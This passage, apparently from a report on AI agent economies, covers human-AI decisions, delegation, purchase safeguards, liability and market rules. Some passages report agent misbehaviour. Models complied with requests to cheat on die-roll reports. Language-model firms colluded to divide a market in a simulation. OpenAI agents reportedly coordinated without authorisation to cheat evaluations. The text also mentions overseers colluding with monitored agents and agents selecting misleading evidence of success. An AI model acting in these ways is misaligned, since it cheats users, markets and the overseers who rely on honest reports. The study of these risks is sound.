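Hila offers no data, and the equations don't determine which outcome will occur. The argument is also weaker where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. In the cottage example, people start checking again for their own sake if unchecked work pushes the error rate above 1.5%.

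### When people and AI decide together

These models assume that a person who checks improves the result. Experiments suggest this depends on who is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

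Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

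In the hotel task, participants would also have scored 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgement on the rest, so their decisions about when to overrule it seem to have added nothing. In the bird task, no random mixture could have scored above 81%, so participants must have recognised many of the images that the AI got wrong. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been correct on about 95% of the images, so 90% is close to the most anyone could score by choosing between their answers.

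The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since improved at many tasks, so there may now be more tasks, like the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy. But accuracy against an answer key is a poor guide to purchases, because they often depend on the buyer's taste. For example, Maya knows better than any agent whether she would mind staying in a dormitory.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice, or stating how confident it was, made no significant difference. A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests a reason: most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. People and AI together did somewhat better in the experiments that did, though this evidence is tentative. Explanations were associated with gains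 when participants also received this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Someone who never learns the outcome can't learn when to trust the advice. Shoppers may often be in this position, as participants in Project Deal were when they didn't notice that their agents had got them worse deals.

How people and AI divide the work may matter too. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health care studies and found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

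### When variety pays

Combining people and AI seems to work better when the task is to create something than when it is to choose from a list. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that human-AI combinations did 0.19 standard deviations better than the better of the person or the AI alone on creative tasks, and 0.27 worse on decisions. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the results came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

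*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed groups of people and AI with a word game. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player received the best guess so far. In mixed games, a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round, and the people didn't know that AI was involved.

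Mixed groups did best, with an average top score per round of 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone. Groups of only people scored in between and had almost caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was mainly speed. The AI's weakness was guessing near the hint it had received, which it did in 99% of its rounds, even when the hint was poor. Only 37% of the words in a Gemini game were distinct, compared with 58% in a mixed game. People supplied new directions, and the AI did much better with their hints than with its own. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score only to 72.8.

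The game counts only the best guess, so variety helps and bad guesses do no harm. If each guess has a 20% chance of being good, ten independent guesses include at least one good one 89% of the time, while ten identical guesses do so only 20% of the time. When someone classifies a hotel review or pays for a flight, only one answer counts, and a second opinion helps only if they can tell which answer is better. A person can therefore let an agent explore freely when it collects ideas for a holiday, but needs to take more care when it books one.

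Simple bots can help people coordinate for a similar reason. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups solve a coordination problem. For example, neighbours who each want a different parking day from the people next door may reach an arrangement with one remaining clash that nobody can fix by changing only their own day. A bot's random change can disrupt that arrangement and let the group find a better one. This works because the neighbours all want the clashes to end, whereas a trading program that acted at random would lose money to other traders.

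Where interests conflict, it matters whether people know they are dealing with software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots in a repeated prisoner's dilemma got more cooperation out of people than other people did. Telling participants that their partner was a bot removed this advantage, so disclosure can reduce cooperation even though it is useful for holding agents to account. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people and were keen to exploit the agents.

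### Does delegation make people less honest?

Delegation can make people more generous in some games. Han and colleagues review experiments on the collective-risk dilemma, including *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In this game, members of a group contribute money towards a target and risk a loss if the group misses it. Groups reached the target more often when each member picked an agent or programmed one in advance. A likely reason is that the agent commits the person to a plan, so she can't stop contributing in anger after others give too little. But the individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

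The results are different when a person can profit from a lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report die rolls that only they could see, and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reports to a machine:

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
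|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. The figure for the dial may overstate dishonesty a little, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, although changing the dial's labels made no difference. To cheat with a rule, someone has to write that a roll of 2 should become a 6, whereas with the dial she only has to favour profit over accuracy. Vague instructions can therefore also benefit the person who gives them. Someone who tells an agent to get the biggest refund it can may gain from a lie that she never had to ask for.

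When people instructed a human or AI agent in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask it of AI agents significantly more often than of human ones. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and three other models behaved similarly. A strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating worked best at preventing it, but someone would have to write one for every task. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

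This doesn't mean that every kind of delegation erodes good behaviour. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated partners about as kindly when the partners had chosen to leave a decision to a language model as when the model had taken it over by chance. The die-roll task, in which people can gain privately from an easy lie with no visible victim, is closer to filing an expense claim than to giving a gift.

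### What each safeguard prevents

A user doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. The safeguards available to her stop different mistakes:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A large loss from one error or theft | The wrong item at an allowed price | Blocks some good purchases |
| Signed authorisation | Orders from impostors, or outside the signed terms | A poor choice within those terms | Setting it up, and getting sellers to accept it |
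| Confirmation | Errors that the user recognises in time | Errors that she overlooks | Her time, and delay |
| Log | Disputes about what happened | The loss itself | Privacy, and the time to read it |
| Refund | A lasting loss on things that can go back | Losses on used or perishable goods | Falls largely on the seller, and so partly on prices |

A spending limit should cover the total as well as each payment. Tech Times, a trade publication, reports that by late April 2026 about 69,000 agents had made more than 165 million payments through x402, a system for very small payments in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar). That comes to about 2,400 payments per agent, averaging 30 cents each. A limit of $1 per payment would have let the average agent spend its whole $725. Asking the user to approve each payment would have been wasteful, since a $3 check costs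 ten times as much as a 30-cent payment.

A signed authorisation is a digital record of what the user allows, such as one private room for three nights in June at no more than $150 a night. The user's signature lets the seller's software verify the terms before it accepts an order, and changing them later makes the signature invalid. Tech Times also describes Mastercard's "Know Your Agent" scheme, which gives registered agents cryptographic credentials so that sellers can tell them from malicious bots. These credentials identify the agent placing an order, but they don't show whether its user would want the order.

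The checking rule explains why people should mainly confirm steps that are costly or hard to undo. If Maya can cancel a room and would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of doing so, a 1% error rate costs her five cents on average, so a $3 check is a waste. If the room costs $400 and she can't get the money back, the expected loss is $4 and the check is worthwhile. Confirmation also takes time, which is why Ana lost the headphones to buyers whose agents could pay at once.

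In long tasks, the timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people who found a mistake at the end looked back for its origin, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, a check at the end means repeating 26 steps, while a check after step 15 means repeating 11. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way cut the time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The model was designed for agents that fail often, and more reliable ones would need fewer checks. This approach is a form of flexible autonomy in which control returns to the person at planned moments.

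Logs are of little use if the agent writes its own, because an agent that is confused about what it did will record it wrongly. The seller's receipt and the bank's statement are better evidence, but even these can mislead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent may select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful.

A refund reduces the total loss only if the seller can sell the item again. Otherwise, as with a hotel room for a night that has passed, it just moves the loss from the buyer to the seller. A generous refund policy also gives the user less reason to check the agent's purchases, so the sellers who offer one have the most to gain from clear signed terms.

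### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly

In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the agent paid, and the law is unclear in some cases. Regulation E is the federal rule on disputes over electronic transfers. Tech Times reports that it lets a consumer authorise a payment by a "card, code, or other means", which could include handing authority to an agent. The rule doesn't address what happens if the agent buys the wrong item or ignores an instruction. One could argue that the consumer authorised the payment when she gave the agent her card details, or that she authorised only the purchases she had described. A signed authorisation would give her better evidence for the second view, but a bank or court might still reject that view.

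A consumer who pays by card may still be able to dispute the charge, because card networks run a process for reversing disputed charges. That process doesn't cover stablecoin payments. If the purchase goes through x402, according to the same account, she has no card issuer to appeal to and no claim under Regulation E, and it is unclear whether the agent's provider, the seller or she herself is liable. She will probably bear the loss unless the provider or the seller agrees to pay. Neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state regulator had proposed rules on liability for agents' purchases when Tech Times published its report in 2026. Other countries' laws may differ.

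The design of the checkout also affects where a buyer can take a complaint. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, keeps the shop as the official seller, so the buyer can at least complain to the shop. Many people avoid the problem by making the payment themselves. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had started using it, and user research found that people were happy to ask ChatGPT what to buy but unwilling to pay inside the chat.

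A user who bears the loss has a reason to check the agent's work, but she can't make the agent more accurate. Suppose its provider could halve the 1% error rate in the cottage example for 50 cents per booking. That would save Maya $1 and her friends $1.50 on average. The provider has little reason to do it if it pays for none of the mistakes and users rarely notice which agents make fewer. If it had to cover Maya's losses, spending the 50 cents would save it $1 on average. But Maya would then have no financial reason to check or to give clear instructions, and her friends would still bear their $300 loss from a mistake unless the provider had to compensate them too.

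## Which rules could keep an economy of agents in check?

Harm can arise even when no agent makes a mistake, as in Braess's network, and making providers pay for their agents' mistakes would not prevent it. Preventing it takes rules for the whole system, such as charges on harmful choices, barriers between markets, registration of agents, and limits on how fast agents act or how many rely on one model.

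### Why testing each agent is not enough

Developers usually test an AI system on its own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which agents can fail together even if each of them passes such a test:

- Miscoordination: the agents want the same result but choose actions that don't fit together. Two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash may swerve into the same gap.
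- Conflict: the agents want different things and miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them, as the drivers in Braess's network do.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where they should compete, as pricing programs do when they keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. One agent may know something that another doesn't. A small change can spread through a network of agents. Competition or training may reward bad behaviour. Agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops. Agents may be unable to make promises that others believe, or may gain from making threats. A group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has. Attackers can target the dealings between agents as well as the agents themselves.

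Making each agent do what its principal wants doesn't remove these conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes networks of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without authorisation during an evaluation. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* puts the number of agents at 1,200.

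### A toll on the new road

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause. Suppose the city charges drivers an amount worth 25 minutes of their time to use the link between A and B. With 2,000 cars on each old route, the route over the link takes 40 minutes, so the toll makes it equivalent to a 65-minute trip, the same as the old routes. Any driver who switched to it would add slightly to the traffic and end up slightly worse off. Nobody gains by switching, so all trips take 65 minutes again.

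A toll this high keeps the link empty, which the city could also achieve by closing it. A slightly lower toll does better. When n drivers use the link, it saves each of them 25 − n/200 minutes. Drivers keep joining until this saving has fallen to the level of the toll, which gives the following results:

| Toll, in minutes | Drivers on the link | Average trip | Average trip plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
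| 25 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 67.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 |

The best toll is 22.5 minutes because it equals the total delay that one more driver on the link causes. With 500 drivers on the link, the road from B to End carries 2,250 cars, and an extra car delays each of them by 0.01 minutes. But each driver's travel time plus any toll then comes to 67.5 minutes, more than if the city had closed the link. Drivers are better off with the toll than with the link closed only if the city returns the revenue, which is worth about 2.8 minutes to each of the 4,000 drivers.

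To set this toll in advance, the city must know how many people drive, how traffic slows each road, and how much money drivers' time is worth to them. The value of time is easy to get wrong. If an hour is worth $12 to everyone, a toll worth 25 minutes is $5. But if an hour is worth $24 to half of the drivers, $5 is worth only 12.5 minutes to them, so all 2,000 of them use the link. They arrive in 60 minutes, while the others need 75.

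The city can learn some of this by trial and error, raising the toll until traffic improves. Stockholm tested a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, and traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. Drivers who let an app choose their route may respond differently from drivers who choose for themselves, because a toll has no effect on an app that ranks routes only by travel time, even though the user pays the toll.

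### Fines for dividing a market

Collusion is harder to observe than the number of cars on a road. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether fines could prevent it. In their simulation, two firms run by language models each decided how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival.

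The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, firms had no rules beyond making a profit. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the quantities that the firms produced. If it found signs that firms had divided the market, it sent a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in extreme cases suspended the firm. Firms that changed their behaviour could work off their penalties.

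Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with fines. The difference between having no rules and having the ban could be due to chance, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. Fines reduced collusion in all three models and all three mixed pairs.

Knowing the rules was not enough to make the agents obey. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The size of the fine and the chance of detection therefore matter. The two sellers in the earlier example each earn 10 at a high price and 5 if they compete at a low one. A 35% fine leaves them 6.5 each, so the high price still earns more. A 75% fine leaves 2.5, so competing earns more. But if the regulator notices the high price only half of the time, a 75% fine leaves an average of 6.25, and the sellers go back to the high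 price. Even a fine of their whole profit would then leave an average of 5, the same as competing.

A weakness of the experiment is that the program fined firms for the same two things the researchers used to measure collusion, concentration and specialisation. Firms that learned to avoid the fines would therefore also appear to collude less. Total profit fell by 16%, but some of that was the fines, so it is unclear how much buyers gained.

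Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Firms could get relief from penalties once market concentration, measured as the sum of their squared market shares, fell to 0.65. Two firms with 77% and 23% of a market score 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, so they could qualify for relief while still dividing the market quite unevenly. A stricter threshold could punish firms that are doing nothing wrong. If each firm makes one good more cheaply than its rival, some specialisation lowers costs, and a regulator who doesn't know those costs can't tell how much to allow.

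### Separate markets for agents

A regulator who can't predict how agents will behave could instead try to contain the damage. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone planned them and by how easily events inside affect the human economy and the other way round, which they call permeability. For example:

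| | Sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market that uses play money | A supervised market whose currency people can exchange within limits |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade mostly among themselves because people find it hard to deal with them | Agents that use ordinary shops and banks |

Tomašev and colleagues think that, on our current course, a large agent economy will emerge spontaneously and be highly permeable, meaning that money and shocks can pass easily between it and the human economy. They suggest giving agents their own currencies and having people supervise the exchange of those currencies for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents is less likely to spread to the human economy.

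A barrier between markets protects people only if they have little at stake on the other side of it. Suppose households and firms hold agent tokens worth $10 billion, and the exchange lets them convert only $100 million a day. If the tokens lose half their value, the limit prevents a rush to sell, but the owners are still $5 billion poorer and may cut their spending.

They would also gain little from a market in which they had little at stake. An agent in a fully sealed market can't buy people real goods, such as coffee, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that such a market would be useless. Each firm also has a reason to get around the barrier, because a firm that connects its agents to outside customers keeps the profit while everyone bears the added risk of a crash. Because of this externality, the barrier needs enforcement.

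No one has tested a separate currency as a barrier in a large agent economy. The flash crash shows why one might want a barrier, but not whether this kind would work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend small supervised trials, such as letting agents manage the electricity on a university campus.

### Equal budgets and common missions

A planned market could also give people a more equal start. Tomašev and colleagues build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend. Each user's agent would receive an equal budget of tokens to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining tokens to their own.

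Suppose Dana and Eli want the same holiday flat, and each has 100 tokens. The flat is worth 40 tokens to Dana and 25 to Eli. Their agents agree that Dana gets it and pays Eli 15. Neither would want to swap afterwards, because Dana values the flat and her remaining 85 tokens at 125, more than Eli's 115 tokens, while Eli would value Dana's share at only 110. Eli can use the extra 15 tokens for something he cares about more. In an auction with ordinary money, a richer Eli might have outbid Dana even though the flat mattered less to him.

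Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. In Project Deal, for example, the stronger model got better prices. People without agents would be left out unless someone acted for them. Someone who opened ten accounts would receive 1,000 tokens instead of 100, so the market would have to check that each account belongs to a different person. Tomašev and colleagues mention iris scans and vouching by people already verified. Both require people to give up some privacy or make some effort. If people can freely buy tokens with dollars, the rich can buy bigger budgets.

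Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", which would direct many agents towards a public goal such as limiting climate change. A public body might pay tokens for useful work, and an agent that relied on others would share its payment with them. The scheme's success depends on how well the body can measure the goal. If it pays for each tree planted, agents can earn the most by planting cheap seedlings that soon die. Paying for trees that are alive after ten years would be better, but the agents and their principals would have to wait that long for the money. Governments have also tried to organise human economies around missions, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that in many areas this has yet to produce results. Critics say that officials tend to pick favoured industries and that progress on one mission can set back another.

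### Who answers for an agent?

Fines and equal budgets require the authorities to know whose agent they are dealing with. People have birth records and identity documents, and companies must register before they can sue or be sued. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent. Anyone can copy software, so a banned agent could return under a new name within minutes.

Registration would link each agent to a person or company, and a traceable identifier would let others check the link. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could verify the signature. These checks need not reveal everything about the person or company behind an agent. Ana's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has enough money for $70 headphones without revealing that she would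 pay $90.

Good records of past deals can support cooperation among strangers, because an agent that cheats one partner can lose the next. Hadfield and Koh note that private institutions that kept such records helped medieval trade grow before modern regulation. They also cite theoretical work showing that permanent records can do harm. If buyers choose only agents with long histories of good deals, a better newcomer never gets a chance. Deleting old records would help newcomers, but it would also help agents that had cheated. Agents may also falsify their records.

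Registration identifies a person but doesn't settle whether she must pay for the harm. Courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an agent told only to "make $1 million" may do many things its principal didn't foresee. If several agents contribute to the harm, Hammond and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, under which the victim can claim the full amount from any one of those responsible. A court must still find that someone was responsible.

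Hadfield and Koh's other option is to treat the agent as a legal person, much like a company, with its own assets that a court could seize. But the agent may own too little to make its owner careful. Suppose an agent with $1,000 has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 in damage, and its owner could remove the risk for $100. The expected damage is $500, so the precaution is worthwhile. If the victims can take only the agent's $1,000, however, the owner's expected loss is $10, and she won't pay $100 to avoid it. She would pay if the law required the agent to hold more than $10,000, but that requirement would also keep out people who can't set aside that much, leaving the market to larger firms.

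Governments could also license agents for work in fields such as law or finance, but regulators' lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle. A safety agency can test a car without knowing how the factory works, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging a large AI model requires access to its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Even if companies had to share this information, they could select what to show, just as banks have learned to prepare for stress tests. Licensing costs also favour incumbents. A $1 million test adds $1 per user for a firm with a million users and $100 per user for one with 10,000.

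### Limits on speed

Feedback loops are most dangerous when they run faster than people can respond, which is why stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price moves. Tomašev and colleagues want similar protection throughout the agent economy. Automated systems would monitor transactions and could immediately freeze suspicious ones. A second set of automated systems would examine those cases, and people would judge only the hardest.

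The second layer matters because it can greatly reduce the number of cases people have to review. Suppose agents make a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and an overseer catches 99% of the frauds but also freezes 1% of the honest payments. It then freezes 99 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments. If a second overseer checks the frozen payments, is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, people have to review only about 98 frauds and 100 honest payments. But if both overseers run on the same model and make the same mistakes, people still have to review more than 10,000 payments. An overseer may also collude with the agents it is supposed to watch, and Hammond and colleagues find that few researchers have studied how well oversight schemes withstand such collusion.

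Speed limits delay honest trades and make prices react to news more slowly. Traders can also avoid the limits by moving to a market without them, so the limits work best when every important market has the same rule.

Rules that limit how often sellers can change prices do little about collusion between patient sellers. Suppose a law lets sellers change prices only once a day. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth 99.99% of a dollar today, so the threat of a price war tomorrow is almost as strong as the threat of one in five minutes. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that a different market rule, a smaller minimum step between share prices, may weaken trading programs' incentive to collude.

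### Limits on size and on shared models

One rule would cap the share of agents that may run on one model, to make errors less correlated. In the earlier coffee example, the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.3. If errors are independent between models, a million agents are worth about ten independent ones when split equally among three models, and about 17 when split equally among five. But if errors also have a correlation of 0.2 between models, moving from three models to five raises that number only from 4.3 to 4.5. The cap would then force many people to give up their preferred model for almost no benefit.

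The second case may be closer to the truth, since Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors. Mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, when there were no rules, pairs of firms with different models colluded about as much as pairs with the same model.

A regulator would first have to find out which products depend on which models. Hammond and colleagues recommend publishing maps of these connections, known as ecosystem graphs. Publishing the maps costs less than a cap and would also show which supplier's failure could stop many agents at once, although companies may not want to reveal their suppliers.

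Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make large organisations easier to run. They cite a model in which an economy of specialised firms suddenly gives way to a few very large ones once the cost of running many lines of business falls far enough. Limiting firm size could preserve competition, but would give up any savings from larger-scale production. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers, so size alone is a poor reason to break up a firm.

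### What each rule misses

The categories that Hammond and colleagues use help to show where these rules would need support from others:

| Rule | Main target | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls and fines | Conflict and collusion that the regulator can measure | Hidden coordination, and harms that nobody has priced |
| Separate markets | Failures that spread through a network | Conflict and collusion inside the market |
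| Registration and liability | Fraud, broken promises and fake identities | Harm in which nobody did anything wrong |
| Speed limits | Fast feedback loops | Collusion, and slow loops such as layoffs that reduce spending |
| Caps on shared models | Correlated failures | Errors that all models share, and conflict between different models |

Registration would not help with the drivers in Braess's network, since the city could identify all 4,000 and still find that none had broken a rule. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, as the law treats a company. That could help when agents act together, but the drivers never dealt with one another, so they could hardly have made a different decision as a group.

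None of these rules deals directly with agents that bargain too hard. Hadfield and Koh warn that principals may compete to choose the toughest agents. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each refuse to accept less than 70% of the gain from a deal, their demands total 140% and they never agree. Each principal may still prefer a tough agent, because it does well against a soft one. A fee for failed negotiations would discourage such hard bargaining, but would also penalize agents that rightly walk away from a bad offer.

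The rules also can't target abilities that appear only in large groups of agents until someone knows what to look for. Hammond and colleagues call for testing many agents together, but running these tests would require companies to share commercially sensitive models with competitors. The researchers suggest that government AI safety institutes could coordinate the testing.

### Rules in force by late 2026

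The rules that already apply to agents mostly come from older laws or private companies. They are most developed in financial markets. Since 2010, US exchanges have paused trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, trading venues must be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one, and who is responsible. This is close to the registration that Hadfield and Koh propose, but it covers only trading on financial markets.

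The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It classifies models one at a time and doesn't limit how many agents may depend on the same model. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bans the use of shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing others into adopting the prices these algorithms recommend. The law may not cover sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high without an agreement or coercion.

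Mastercard's "Know Your Agent" scheme, described earlier, is private, so it binds only those who use it. An agent can avoid it by paying in stablecoins.
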